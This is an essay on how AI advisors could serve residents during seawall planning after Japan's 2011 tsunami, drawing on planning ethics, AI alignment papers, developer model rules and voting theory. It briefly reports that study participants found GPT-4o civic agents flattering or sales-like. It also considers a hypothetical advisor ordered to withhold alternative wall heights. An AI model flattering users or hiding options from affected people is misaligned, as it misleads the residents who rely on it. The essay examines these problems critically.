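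Frances Fox Piven, a critic of advocacy planning, believed that the poor needed power, not plans. According to an editor's note to Davidoff's article, she objected that advocate planners unwittingly serve the system and that angry groups would get more by bargaining directly. The Oya case partly supports her. The residents' plan succeeded because the district stayed united and the mayor wanted the same thing. They were also lucky that a bus service on the highway replaced the damaged railway, since a restored track would have needed a wall on its seaward side. But the residents also needed planning to work out how to raise the road. An AI advocate could make such a plan much cheaper to draw up, but it couldn't ensure that the mayor agreed with it.

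A government can also tell its own planners to represent the interests of people who have no planners of their own. Norman Krumholz did this as planning director of Cleveland, and regarded it as advocacy from inside a public agency. A prefecture could give its AI advisor the same instruction, but could also withdraw it.

### An advisor that only informs

Supporters of a neutral advisor argue that evidence cannot settle some disagreements, such as how much a beach is worth. An advisor has no standing to decide such questions for people, but it can still estimate flood depths accurately. They conclude that it should explain the plans and answer questions without recommending anything. Because it would take no side, it would have no client to please.

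A group of citizens in Kesennuma tried this in August 2012, as the arguments over the seawalls were getting worse. The founders of the seawall study group included Miura and many people who ran local companies. Miura explained in a 2015 article that the founders felt people needed to understand the plan from a neutral point of view. In two and a half months they held 13 sessions with a total attendance of more than 2,500. They invited the agencies responsible for the walls, outside experts, politicians at every level and residents of different districts. They put the minutes and documents online and took no position on the walls until after the last session.

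According to Miura, many citizens learned the rules well enough to talk to officials on more equal terms, and the publicity made it hard for officials to ignore residents' consent. Afterwards the study group asked the governor and the agencies to fit the seawalls to local conditions and respect what residents agreed to. In October 2012 the prefectural assembly passed a resolution calling for seawall construction that respected residents' consent. The Reconstruction Agency links the resolution to requests from the group and others. Naiwan's council later drew on the group's knowledge to work out how to combine safety with a view of the sea.

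The sessions didn't settle the height of any wall. The construction program continued with only a little more flexibility, and each district had to negotiate for itself. Some of these talks went badly, as in Koizumi. The group's requests weren't neutral, because asking the government to respect residents' consent means taking a side on who should decide. Miura was a founder of the group and may overrate what it achieved, but openly acknowledges how little the program as a whole changed.

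In June 2014 Miura and a friend set up a separate association to deal with seawall policy in general, so that their campaign wouldn't get mixed up with the search for agreement in Oya. An AI advisor that both informs residents and campaigns for a policy would have the same problem, and using separate systems might be the simplest solution.

In *Beyond the Townhall*, Hausladen, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that help people understand a plan before they vote on it. They asked 200 paid online participants, none recruited in Switzerland, to act as citizens of a fictional city that wanted to redesign a street with more bike lanes and greenery and less parking, as Lausanne was actually planning to do. About half read a web page with text and pictures, and the others got the same facts from narrated 360-degree videos. All of them could then talk to two agents running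 on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Flo answered questions from a prepared set of facts, and Gustavo asked participants questions to help them think through the trade-offs.

About 60% of participants found Flo moderately or very helpful, and ratings for Gustavo were similar. 53% highly trusted what the agents told them. Participants disagreed about whether the agents were neutral. Some felt free to form their own opinion, while others thought they were talking to a salesperson for the project. Eight complained without being asked that the agents, especially Gustavo, agreed too readily or flattered them.

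The study's most useful finding for a neutral advisor concerns what the city left out. The official documents described the design and its benefits but not the cost or timetable, and the researchers kept these omissions in the material they showed participants. When participants talked with Flo, 36% asked what the project would cost and 15% asked how long it would take. Flo had the answers but gave them only to the people who asked. So an advisor can answer every question truthfully and still leave most residents without a fact that many of them would want.

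How the researchers presented the facts also mattered. In comments to the city, 68% of those who watched the videos said something positive, compared with 53% of those who read the web page. The vote was almost the same in both groups, but support of 97% and 95% left little room for a difference. The participants would never have to park on that street, though, and most comments under newspaper articles about the real project were hostile.

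Hausladen and colleagues also argue that presenting both sides can favour the existing order, such as the privileged position of cars in city planning. If most people take parking for granted but expect planners to justify a bike lane, an agent that gives each side equal time doesn't challenge that expectation. The experiment doesn't test this, because the researchers didn't compare agents with different stances. The complaint about a salesperson suggests a bias towards the new project instead. The researchers also noted as a limitation that Gustavo couldn't get four very hostile participants to consider the project's good sides, though they recommend that such agents challenge users' views in general.

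The argument fits Kesennuma quite well, except that the existing order there was the official plan, not the low walls people were used to. Once the government had fixed the height, residents had to show why it should be lower. *Issues surrounding the seawall construction plans proposed by the Japanese government* (2014), an essay from Waseda University, calls it backwards to design a wall first and then ask residents for their consent. An advisor that faithfully explained the plan would have made the same mistake. It would also have told residents, correctly, that the rules required the work to be finished within three years. Miura thinks this lack of time worsened the conflicts, and the government later extended the deadline repeatedly.

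A defender of neutrality can answer that the advisor should then explain the starting point too: who set the height, on what assumptions, and whether anyone can change it. The study group did this in 2013 when it obtained and published the prefecture's working data. This is a good answer, but it requires an advisor that seeks information its government hasn't released, and a government is unlikely to pay for one that does so against its wishes.

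### The public interest

The planning profession accepts a duty to the public that comes before its duty to the client, because planners' work reshapes places for people who didn't hire them, can't dismiss them, and have to rely on their skill and honesty.

Under the American Institute of Certified Planners' *Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct* (2005), planners owe their first obligation to the public interest and have to work out what that is through continuous and open debate. They accept a client's decisions about the aims of the work unless these are illegal or plainly conflict with that obligation. They must not deliberately fail to provide adequate, clear and accurate information, and they have a special responsibility to plan for the needs of disadvantaged people.

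As Davidoff pointed out, people in a society with many groups nearly always dispute what serves the public interest and who belongs to the public. Governor Murai appealed to a silent majority when he left the Naiwan wall too high, but the council that wanted it rebuilt could also claim to speak for the town. An advisor told only to serve "the public interest" would have to choose between them, and its choice would look more authoritative than it was.

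The best reply is that the code is more definite about conduct than about results. An advisor doesn't need a theory of the public interest to know that it shouldn't conceal the cost of a wall. However, the code is harder to enforce against an AI advisor than against a human planner, who can lose her certification for breaking the rules. Because an AI has no career to lose, the penalty would have to fall on the officials who instructed it or the company that supplied it.

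### Norms that the affected people could accept

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, propose that an AI system should follow norms that fit its social role, negotiated and agreed on by everyone with a stake in the system, rather than start from whose wishes to satisfy. They argue that preferences capture people's values poorly and that there is no uncontroversial way to combine the preferences of people who disagree. We judge a mediator, for example, by whether she was fair and kept confidences, not by how far she satisfied everyone's wishes. A planning advisor could have norms of its own, such as telling people who gave it its instructions.

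Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A matter of principle?*, reach a similar position by asking how an AI system's behavior can be justified to the people it affects. They argue that following a user's intentions, or trying to be helpful, honest and harmless, gives a system too little guidance when several parties make competing claims on it. People who have to live with the results also deserve a justification that doesn't depend on values they reject. They therefore want AI systems to follow principles chosen through a fair process, so that alignment means treating people's claims fairly.

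Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position: The Right to AI*, argue that affected communities should help set a system's objectives, its limits and the risks it may take, for example through local AI councils and public audits. They warn that participation is only symbolic if participants have no real power over the outcome.

Supporters and opponents of the wall in Oya could agree on how to decide about it, which suggests that people who disagree about rebuilding might still agree on the rules for an advisor. Miura first wanted to collect signatures against the wall, but learned from talking to people that some supported it. The petition that came out of these conversations asked officials to pause the plan and take residents' views into account. The federation of neighbourhood associations adopted it unanimously, and 1,324 people signed.

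But all the signatories were subject to the plan. Rules for an advisor would also need the consent of the prefecture, which would give up some control over what residents hear. An assembly resolution like the one in 2012 could put pressure on the prefecture, and a national government could make such rules a condition of funding.

### What the model's developer allows

A prefecture would probably build its advisor on a commercial model, and would then have to follow the developer's rules. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, distinguishes operators, who build services on the model, from users, who talk to it. Claude should treat an operator's instructions roughly as an employee treats those of a reasonably trusted employer, and follow restrictions that plausibly have a legitimate reason. But an operator can't turn Claude against its users. Claude should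 tell users when it can't help with something, so they can look elsewhere, and it shouldn't create false impressions through selective framing.

On contested political questions, Claude should by default give balanced information and keep its own opinion to itself, although operators can change this default. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should generally say so plainly. It should do less for people who are neither operators nor users. In a negotiation, for instance, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side but not represent that side's interests.

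OpenAI's *Model Spec*, in its 2025 versions, also ranks instructions. The company's rules come first, then those of the developer who builds the service, then the user's. By default a model should describe the significant views on a disputed question fairly, and it shouldn't steer people towards an agenda of its own by leaving out facts or viewpoints. Developers can change some defaults. OpenAI promises not to let anyone use its models to erode participation in civic processes.

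Under both sets of rules, the prefecture would be the operator or developer, and a resident who talks to the advisor would be a user. An evacuee who never opens the app would be a third party, even if the plan changed her life. The rules protect her from some kinds of harm but give her no say in what the advisor does. The companies wrote these rules for products ranging from coding tools to customer service, so they don't settle how a public body should treat the people it governs.

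### An order to present only the high wall

On 1 December 2013, 74 people met prefectural officials on the island of Oshima to discuss the 11.8-metre wall planned for the bathing beach at Oda-no-hama. Suppose the prefecture had sent an AI advisor instead of officials and told it to present only that wall, and a resident had asked whether the old height was possible.

A strictly loyal advisor would talk about the high wall and avoid the question. The real officials instead answered that they wouldn't necessarily insist on a Level 1 wall if local people all agreed on restoring the old one and the problems this raised could be solved, according to Miyagi Prefecture's summary of the meeting. Two months later the prefecture went back to the old height, the first time it had given up the Level 1 standard on a coast it managed (Nagamine, 2015, *Is It Possible to Change the Seawall Plan Impeding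 Reconstruction?*). A strictly loyal advisor could have kept the islanders from learning that an exception was possible just when they needed to agree to ask for one.

The instruction is doubtful even if the advisor should be loyal to its client. The assembly, which belongs to the same elected government as the department giving the order, had resolved a year earlier that wall building should respect residents' consent. A loyal advisor should at least point this out to the department before complying.

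Davidoff could accept the instruction if the islanders had an advisor too. That advisor could have cited what residents said at the meeting: nobody had died at the beach, and in a test that July about 1,000 bathers had reached high ground within five minutes. It could also have suggested the solution adopted at the neighbouring beach, Tanaka-hama, where the prefecture kept the wall at 3.9 metres and raised the land behind it to the Level 1 height. But it would have needed the data that the study group had posted that September. Without such data, or without an advisor of their own, the islanders would have heard only one side.

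An advisor whose role is only to inform can't remain neutral if it follows the prefecture's order to present only the high wall. It could present the wall as the prefecture's proposal and tell residents that it was told to leave out other plans. If the prefecture also forbade that disclosure, the advisor should decline the job. Without these restrictions, it would describe all three designs and what each would protect, and would not recommend one.

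An advisor serving the public interest would also refuse to hide the alternatives, but it could then recommend one. It would weigh the beach and the 2.2 billion yen that the lower wall saved against the risk to a driver on the coast road. It might recommend the high wall, in which case the islanders could challenge its reasoning.

Under Anthropic's constitution, the prefecture could probably restrict the advisor to explaining the prefecture's own proposal. The advisor would still have to tell the resident that it couldn't discuss other heights, and it couldn't claim that there were none. That is better than evasion, but the resident may not know whom to ask instead.

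The prefecture has to answer for its plan at elections, so it is entitled to an advisor that argues for the plan, but not to withhold true answers from the islanders about their own beach. A public advisor should therefore take the government's instructions on what to recommend, but not on whether to mention the alternatives or answer a factual question. The prefecture should also publish every instruction it gives the advisor, so that the islanders would know if information was being withheld and the assembly could ask the department why it had given an order that conflicted with the resolution.

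## Who counts as affected, and what a small group can claim

Many people besides the 74 who met officials on Oshima had an interest in the wall. Some islanders had moved away, drivers used the coast road, and taxpayers all over Japan were going to pay for the work. An AI planning advisor that gathers views has to decide which of these people to count, and how much weight to give a small group's wishes when a plan would harm that group far more than anyone else.

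### A say for everyone affected

Under the all-affected principle, people should be able to influence the collective decisions that affect them. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, note that many people like it for its simplicity. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, gives a more exact version: competent adults should have an equal right to take part in a decision if, and only if, it is likely to affect their interests significantly. The principle differs from the rule that everyone who has to obey a law should have a say in making it. For example, a hazard zone ordinance limits what landowners may build. A deckhand who rents a room inland has nothing to obey, but the ordinance may determine whether her employer stays in the harbour.

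Whom a decision affects depends on the options. In the invented bay with three streets, a choice between a 5-metre wall and an 8-metre one affects only whether Temple Street's 50 households can rebuild in place. If the council also considers an 11-metre wall, which would let Market Street's 60 households stay, the decision affects them too. An official who wanted to keep them out of the discussion could leave that wall off the list.

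The political philosopher Robert Goodin addressed this problem in a 2007 article that Lagerspetz discusses. Suppose one option would affect only A and the other only B. If only the people actually affected may vote, A has the vote if the first option wins and B has it if the second does, so nobody knows who may vote until the vote is over. Goodin concluded that everyone whom any possible option might affect should have a say. But the money for a wall could pay for almost anything else, so the possible options have no natural limit. He accepted that this means giving "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world". Since that is impractical, he suggested looking for arrangements that come close to it.

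Lagerspetz objects that people turned to the principle to decide where to draw the line, and Goodin's version doesn't draw one. Coming closer to the ideal doesn't help either, because even if the whole world can't vote on a wall in Koizumi, it doesn't follow that all of Japan should. Lagerspetz also thinks that including too many people can harm those with a real stake, and imagines a thousand such people voting alongside a million others. Goodin had argued that the million would vote at random and cancel each other out. Lagerspetz replies that they might well vote on old prejudices, or on wishes about how other people should live, and the outcome for the thousand would then depend on them.

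This is a good argument against giving too many people a vote, but an advisor mostly deals in information. Asking a driver what the wall means to him doesn't take away anyone's vote. The advisor can follow Goodin when it looks for people who might gain or lose, including under plans not yet being considered. It can then report how large each effect is and let the council or the assembly decide who votes.

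### Owners, tenants, evacuees and taxpayers

Planners usually start with the people who live nearby. Goodin (2024), in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, argues that what matters is how often, how deeply and how certainly people affect one another, and in how many areas of life, and that living close together was only ever a rough sign of this. He is writing about national elections and globalization, but a tsunami can also make proximity a poor guide to who affects whom within a single town.

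This happened in the Okawa district of Ishinomaki, at the mouth of a river, where 418 of 2,489 people died. About 400 households from four settlements moved inland, most of them to a housing complex about 15 km away. *Reconstruction from the Perspective of a Small Community* (Nakajima, 2021), by a newspaper reporter who followed the district for ten years, describes fishers who still work on a shore where nobody may live. The seawall affects how they reach their boats every working day, but an advisor that surveyed only the people living beside it would miss them.

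Landowners are the easiest to find, because the municipality has to buy their plots or give them new ones. A tenant on the same street won't be on the list of owners, though she may have lost just as much of her daily life. Evacuees who live elsewhere are a large group. In Miyagi alone, 20,000 people were still displaced in 2017, according to *Uprooted by tsunami* (Thiri, 2021). Those who have registered at a new address won't be on the old town's register, even if they still hope to go back. Residents of the towns that take evacuees in are also affected, but they don't elect the council that draws up the plan.

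National taxpayers have a large stake in the rebuilding program, though only a small one in any single wall. Reconstruction spending up to fiscal 2020 was about 300,000 yen per person in Japan. Going back to the old wall at Oda-no-hama saved 2.2 billion yen, or about 17 yen per person. That hardly gives taxpayers a claim to a say over one beach, but the same saving at all 621 coastal sites would be worth more than 10,000 yen to each of them. They therefore have a reasonable claim to a say in the national rule on wall heights and in what the state will pay for.

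Planners often call the people they consult "the community". In *Reorganization of Social Order after a Tsunami*, Kimura studied how the main groups in Maehama, a district of Ofunato, dealt with one another between March 2011 and June 2012. Kimura argues that "community" isn't always the right word, because it can hide how many different groups there are inside the district and beyond it.

Okawa had the same problem when it debated what to do with its ruined primary school, where 74 children and 10 staff had died or gone missing. Some residents wanted to keep the building to remember what happened, and others couldn't bear to see it. Opinion at the settlements' meetings was split almost evenly. If an advisor had asked a single representative what Okawa wanted, about half of its people would have disagreed with the answer.

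People who are counted as affected may still go unheard. Ishinomaki surveyed Okawa's residents in April, June and September 2011, but many of them don't remember the surveys. Some who remember say they couldn't answer questions about growing rice when they didn't know what would happen the next day. Fishers, who keep different hours, found it hard to attend meetings, as did women and people who worked outside the district. Nakajima adds that the worse someone's losses were, the harder it was for them to attend.

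Officials kept planning the seawall at Nagatsura, a settlement in Okawa, because nobody had particularly objected at a meeting in June 2013. Residents heard nothing more until May 2015, a month before work began. They then protested that the wall would make the moorings harder to reach and obstruct a shrine procession, but the work went ahead. An advisor should keep a list of the affected people it hasn't reached and try again to reach them before work begins.

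### Votes weighted by stake

Suppose a town with 100 households on the shore and 300 inland has to choose between a wall with a gate for the harbour and a solid wall with a faster road along the top. Both walls protect people equally well. The shore households earn their living from the harbour, while the inland households would save a few minutes a day on the road. Say each shore household has a stake of 5 and each inland household a stake of 1. The shore loses 300 to 100 if all votes count equally, but wins 500 to 300 if each vote is weighted by the household's stake.

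In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) defend this second way of counting. They argue that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it, meaning how much it affects their interests. Money is only one of these interests, and feeling strongly about a question isn't enough to justify extra power. They think equal votes express equal respect when stakes are roughly equal, as in a general election, but when stakes are very unequal, equal votes let people who are hardly affected overrule those who are most affected.

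Their main formal result links these weights to the overall good. Let I(x) stand for how well a person's interests fare under plan x. Let f be a function that makes a gain count for more when the person is badly off. In a choice between plans x and y, the person's vote gets the weight

|f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|.

If everyone votes for the plan that is better for them, the plan with the higher total of f(I) across the population always wins. This is because the votes for a plan add up to what its supporters would gain from it, and the votes against add up to what its opponents would lose, so a plan wins exactly when the gains are larger than the losses.

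The square root is one choice of f that gives priority to the badly off. A family in temporary housing that would go from 1 point to 4 has a weight of √4 − √1 = 1. A comfortable household would have to go from 16 points to 25 to get the same weight, since √25 − √16 is also 1, so a gain of three points for the family counts as much as a gain of nine for the household.

The weights also depend on which two plans people are comparing. Temple Street's homes are at stake in the choice between 5 and 8 metres, but not in the choice between 8 and 11, where Market Street has a stake instead. An advisor that gave each street one fixed weight would get both choices wrong.

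Planners who can measure how much each person has at stake may still need a vote because, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue, they often know this roughly without knowing which option the person prefers. A planner can see that many fishers' lives depend on the wall without knowing whether each is more afraid of the next wave or of losing her mooring.

They also point out that equal votes can produce the same outcome if people with little at stake abstain. In the example, 201 of the 300 inland households would have to do so. But Nakajima's account suggests that after a disaster, the people with the most at stake may be the ones who stay away.

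The greatest difficulty is deciding who sets the stakes. If the shore households' stake is 3 instead of 5, the vote is tied, and if it is 2, they lose 200 to 300. An official or AI advisor who estimates it at 2.5 rather than 3.5 therefore decides the vote. Asking people to rate their own stakes wouldn't solve this, because the inland households would win 600 to 500 if they said 2 instead of 1.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey would use a theory of social justice to determine each person's stakes in a decision. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, object that people disagree about justice and should settle that disagreement democratically, so nobody should build one theory into the vote weights beforehand. They would measure stakes by how many of a person's interests the decision affects, how important those interests are to her, and how much the decision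 changes them. They also claim that Brighouse and Fleurbaey's method gives two equally well-off people equal stakes even if the decision affects one hugely and the other barely. This claim doesn't fit the formula, in which a person's weight grows with the size of the change. Their objection about disagreement is stronger, but it also applies to their own proposal, because people will disagree about which interests are important.

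Weighted votes could also favour the rich, since a hotel company may have more money at stake on a beach than all the fishers together. Angell and Huseby reply that a large sum of money doesn't always mean a strong interest. A few poor people who stand to lose a site that matters to their traditional way of life may have a stronger claim than a billionaire with an investment there. Most people would probably agree, but neither paper gives a formula that an advisor could use to work out how much stronger the claim is.

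An advisor shouldn't set the weights itself. It could instead report that the gate is the better choice only if the harbour matters more than three times as much to a shore household as the road does to an inland one. The council could then look at the fishers' incomes and the minutes saved, and debate whether that ratio is plausible.

### What moving does to people

Research on people who moved after the tsunami can replace some of the guesswork about what people have at stake. The most informative studies come from Iwanuma, a city of 44,000 in Miyagi, where the water covered 48% of the land. Researchers had surveyed the city's residents aged 65 and over for a study of healthy ageing in August 2010, seven months before the disaster, so they didn't have to rely on survivors' memories of life before it.

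*Residential relocation and change in social capital* (Hikichi, Sawada and colleagues, 2017) used a second survey from October 2013 to see how 3,421 of these people had changed. Of these, 79 had moved into temporary housing with their neighbours, and 96 had moved on their own, either into housing the city assigned by lottery or into a home they found themselves. The researchers combined four answers into a score for socializing and participation: how often people met friends, how many friends they had met in the past month, and how often they went to sports clubs and hobby clubs.

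| Change linked to the move, with 95% confidence interval | Moved as a group (79 people) | Moved individually (96 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Socializing and participation | +0.053 (0.011 to 0.095) | −0.039 (−0.074 to −0.003) |
| Trust, mutual help and attachment to the area | −0.033 (−0.069 to 0.004) | −0.064 (−0.096 to −0.032) |

The scores have no everyday unit, but one answer gives an idea of the size of the change. The group movers went from 3.93 to 4.40 on a six-point scale of how often they met friends. Moving together seems to have kept people in contact without making them trust one another more. Hikichi and colleagues suggest that cramped temporary housing with little privacy caused friction.

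The main weakness is that survivors chose how to move. They had to decide while still in emergency shelters, and some took the individual option to get out sooner. People who were close to their neighbours may have been more likely to wait for the group move. When the researchers looked only at the 523 people from the flooded area, the gain for group movers rose to 0.076, while the loss for individual movers shrank to 0.016, with an interval that included zero. The evidence is therefore stronger for the benefit of moving together than for the harm of moving alone, at least for socializing. All the participants were over 65 and had moved into temporary housing, not to a permanent site uphill.

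*Six-year follow-up study of residential displacement and health outcomes* (Hikichi, Aida and colleagues, 2021) found that group movers had more depressive symptoms and a higher body mass index two and a half years after the disaster. After five and a half years, neither difference was statistically significant. At both points, people who had moved individually were less able to manage everyday tasks and had a higher risk of cognitive impairment.

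A review of such research, *Learning From Natural Experiments to Accelerate Demographic Research on Climate-Related Threats*, reports that moving after a disaster generally seems to worsen health, though some people who left a place with a chronic hazard became healthier. It warns that people's health can also influence whether they move. In Iwanuma, for example, frailer people may have been more likely to move alone.

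The people who already lived where the evacuees arrived were affected too. *Evaluation of Trust Within a Community After Survivor Relocation* (Gero, Aida and colleagues, 2020) studied 3,250 older residents of Iwanuma who hadn't moved. For each additional displaced person within 100 metres of a resident's home, the odds were about 8% higher that the resident's trust in others had become "much weaker" rather than stayed the same. However, only 12 people gave that answer, and the odds of answering "weaker" didn't rise. Of the residents, 589 said their trust in people in their own area had grown, and 73 said it had fallen.

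Gero and colleagues think the strain appeared where large groups moved in together. If so, group moves were better for survivors but harder on their new neighbours. Because the finding is based on 12 people, an advisor shouldn't use it to argue against group moves, but it is a good reason to consult the host district before choosing a site.

Waiting for a new home can also do harm. Thiri reports that Miyagi planned more than 15,000 public housing units for 2011 to 2015 and had finished 1,351 by 2014. Thiri concludes that plans focused on reducing risk, which involved slow construction projects, scattered communities and broke up their social ties. Thiri uses "vulnerability" to mean how little residents and their towns could shape the recovery of their own area, rather than personal traits such as age or poverty, as the word is often used. In this sense, having no say is part of what harms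 people. The study draws on interviews with officials, public records, and a few days at a temporary housing site with five main respondents. This evidence can suggest how the harm comes about but not how common it is, and the region was already losing people before 2011.

In Ogatsu, a district of small fishing villages in Ishinomaki, the number of households hoping to move back fell by 48.0% between 2011 and 2017. Yamanaka, Sato and Fujimoto, who had helped survivors plan their move, found in *Reconstruction Area Opinions of Affected Households and Locations of New Towns* (2018) that the fall was steepest where the damage was heavy or the new site took too long. The district got 16 new sites with a view of the sea and access to a harbour. Many of those who came back were elderly people who worked in fishing and needed to live near the harbour with people they knew.

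A fall like this could leave a group too small to win even when votes are weighted by stake. If the number of shore households in the example falls by 48%, from 100 to 52, those that remain have 260 votes between them and lose to the 300 inland. Each still has as much at stake in the harbour as before, and they lose only because their neighbours gave up waiting.

### Losing once, losing always, losing more

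A small group isn't wronged merely by being outvoted. If Temple Street's residents want the new community hall at the top of the hill and the town votes to build it at the bottom, they have lost fairly and may win next time.

Some groups lose every vote. Suppose the town makes ten decisions in which every household has the same stake, and the 300 inland households always vote together. The 100 shore households lose all ten, and weighting votes by stake wouldn't help them. In *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, Abizadeh argues that pure majority rule conflicts with political equality because numbers are a source of power, so people in a persistent minority have less power than others even though each of them has one vote.

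One remedy is to give everyone the same total voting power and let them divide it among the decisions. Angell and Huseby discuss such a proposal by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca. If each shore household puts its whole vote on the harbour and the inland households spread theirs evenly over ten decisions, the shore has 100 votes on the harbour and the inland households have 30. Angell and Huseby reject the proposal because a person's say in one decision would depend on her votes in others. A family whose home, boat and school were all under discussion would have to choose which one to fight for. Another remedy is to let the shore district decide about its own harbour.

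Okawa had been part of the much larger city of Ishinomaki since a merger in 2005. It asked the city to rebuild its primary school inside the district, but the city closed the school instead. Residents of Nagatsura, one of Okawa's settlements, couldn't stop their seawall, though fishers in Onosaki, another settlement, got a lower one. Nobody could tell from the minutes of one meeting how often the district lost. An advisor that worked with a town for years could record who got what they wanted in each decision and warn the council if the same people kept losing.

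The 52 shore households have a different kind of complaint. Even if this is the only vote they lose, they would lose their livelihoods, while the people who outvoted them would save a few minutes on the road.

### The strongest individual complaint

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed a way of comparing such losses without adding them up. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argues that an action is wrong if it violates any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People can reject a principle only because of what it would do to individuals, so a thousand people's slight complaints don't add up to a strong one.

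In Scanlon's best-known example, an accident at a television station during a World Cup match leaves a technician in great pain from electric shocks. His colleagues can't free him without interrupting the broadcast for fifteen minutes. If they added up the viewers' enjoyment, a large enough audience would justify leaving him there. Scanlon holds that they should rescue him however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint as serious as the technician's.

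Under this test, the harbour should get its gate whether 52 households depend on it or five, because a fisher's living matters more than the few minutes at stake for any one inland household.

But seawalls are meant to save lives, and there the test can let a few people block protection for many. Suppose that closing the harbour mouth would end the livelihoods of ten fishing families but cut the risk of dying in a tsunami by one in a thousand for each of 3,000 residents, saving three lives on average. If each resident can complain only about a risk of one in a thousand, the families' complaint looks stronger, and the town leaves the harbour open. If the town instead considers the complaint of a resident who actually drowns, that complaint is far stronger than the families', and the town closes the harbour. Philosophers who work with Scanlon's theory disagree about which complaint to use.

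Tsunamis make this harder because their victims die together. In the example, the average of three deaths might mean a 1% chance that 300 people die and a 99% chance that nobody does. It would then be misleading to talk about the residents who will drown, as one could talk about the people who will die from a steady danger such as traffic. An advisor that reported only the average, or only each resident's risk, would favour one side of the argument without saying so. It should separately report the chance of the wave and the number of people it would kill.

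Defenders of the test have several replies to the objection that a few people can block protection for everyone. The simplest is compensation. If the town builds the ten families a new wharf or replaces their income, their complaint against closing the harbour weakens, and the wall can go ahead. This works only if the town actually compensates them, and it works better for some losses than for others. Ogatsu's elderly fishers wanted to live near the harbour, among people they knew, and a payment wouldn't have replaced that.

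Planners can also exempt a small group from a rule that suits everyone else. The hazard zone in Okawa bars homes but not work, so fishers could go on using the shore. The fishers in Onosaki began meeting early, in December 2012, and university researchers ran the discussions and put the fishers' questions to the city. At the end of 2015 the city agreed to a 2.6-metre wall, raised above the old one only enough to make up for the sunken ground, while the plan for the Nagatsura coast was 8.4 metres. Officials could grant this more easily because nobody would be living behind the wall. The fishers still had to wait until August 2013 for electricity and until autumn 2016 for running water, and commuting to the boats is hard on the older ones.

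Others would set a threshold and add up losses only if they are serious enough to compare with the strongest complaint. Minutes on a road would then never outweigh someone's living, but the danger to many people's lives could. Angell and Huseby similarly combine weighted votes with a ban on sacrificing some people's vital interests for others' benefit, except in extreme cases. The ban would protect the 52 households from the road, but it would be less useful in Koizumi, where hospital patients had a vital interest in the wall. When both sides have vital interests, it is hard to see how to choose without counting people.

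A threshold seems the most defensible of these replies for a seawall, because it protects a small group from serious losses imposed for other people's convenience without letting the group override other people's safety. It doesn't require a formal veto for the group. The town still has to decide which losses are serious enough to meet the threshold, and an advisor can help by showing which results depend on that decision.

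Exemptions can also go to the wrong people. After the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, Sri Lanka's government barred most rebuilding within 100 metres of the sea in the south and west, and within 200 metres in the north and east. In Aceh, Indonesian planners proposed a coastal buffer about 2 km wide. These fixed distances made no allowance for fishers who needed to live near their boats, yet Sri Lanka treated hotels more leniently, which many fishers resented. Both governments backed away from these plans within about a year.

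A hotel's owners can say as truthfully as a fisher that their business has to be near the beach. To tell the two claims apart, an advisor would have to ask what each person who depends on the business would lose if it moved inland. The hotel's cleaners might turn out to have as strong a claim as the fishers, and a stronger one than the hotel's owners.

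## Turning conflicting preferences into one plan

Even when an advisor knows whom a plan affects and how much each person would lose, the town still needs an aggregation rule to combine their preferences into one plan. Different rules can produce different plans from the same preferences, so choosing a rule is part of the decision.

A hypothetical town of 100 households has three options: a high wall on the shore, a low wall set back from the water, and relocation uphill without a wall. Fifty-five households rank the high wall first, the low wall second and relocation last. The other 45 rank them in the opposite order.

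Under majority rule, the town compares the options two at a time. The high wall beats both the low wall and relocation by 55 to 45, so the town builds it, and 45 households get the option they like least.

### A veto that grows with the group

The economist Hervé Moulin proposed a different rule in 1981. As Peters (2023) explains in *A Note on Rules Achieving Optimal Metric Distortion*, it lets any fraction of the voters, here households, veto the same fraction of the options. A group with share t of the households blocks an option if all its members prefer more than a fraction 1 − t of the options to it. The options that no group can block form the proportional veto core.

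| Option | Group that might block it | Share of the menu the group prefers | Share it has to exceed | Can it block? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High wall | The 45 | 2/3 | 0.55 | Yes |
| Relocation | The 55 | 2/3 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Low wall | The 55 | 1/3 | 0.45 | No |
| Low wall | The 45 | 1/3 | 0.55 | No |

All 100 households together can't block the low wall either, because there is no option they all prefer to it. The low wall is therefore the only option that no group can block, although nobody ranks it first.

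Moulin proved that this rule always leaves at least one option unblocked, and that giving groups any more blocking power would sometimes rule out every option. Suppose 99 households form three groups of 33, and each group ranks a different one of three options last. Blocking one option takes more than a third of the households, so no group can block its last choice. If exactly a third were enough, the groups could together block all three options.

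In *Computing the proportional veto core*, Ianovski and Kondratev (2020) discuss a similar 60–40 split and argue that the right answer depends on what people are choosing. If the options are meeting times, choosing the majority's favourite leaves the hall half empty. If they are candidates for president, a compromise candidate whom 60% of the public keep opposing will get little done. A seawall resembles both cases, because the losing side has to live behind it for decades and the town has to keep paying for its upkeep, which is easier if most people wanted it.

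Rossi (2026) notes in *Regularizing the Veto Core* that researchers have applied the proportional veto core to siting wind farms and managing spent nuclear fuel. In these decisions, too, one place may bear most of the burden.

### How much people care

A ranking doesn't show whether a household likes the low wall almost as much as its favourite option or can hardly stand it. The advisor could find out by asking every household to rate each option from 0 to 10. The table shows two possible sets of ratings, which differ only for the low wall.

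| Option | Rating by each of the 55 | Rating by each of the 45 | Total | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High wall | 10 | 0 | 550 | 0 |
| Relocation | 0 | 10 | 450 | 0 |
| Low wall, if people dislike it | 3 | 2 | 255 | 2 |
| Low wall, if people like it | 8 | 7 | 755 | 7 |

If people dislike the low wall, a rule that adds up the ratings picks the high wall. A rule that protects the worst-off picks the option whose lowest rating is highest. This is the low wall, which few people want but nobody rates 0. If people like the low wall, it wins under both rules. Majority rule and the veto core give the same result in both cases because they use only rankings, which don't change.

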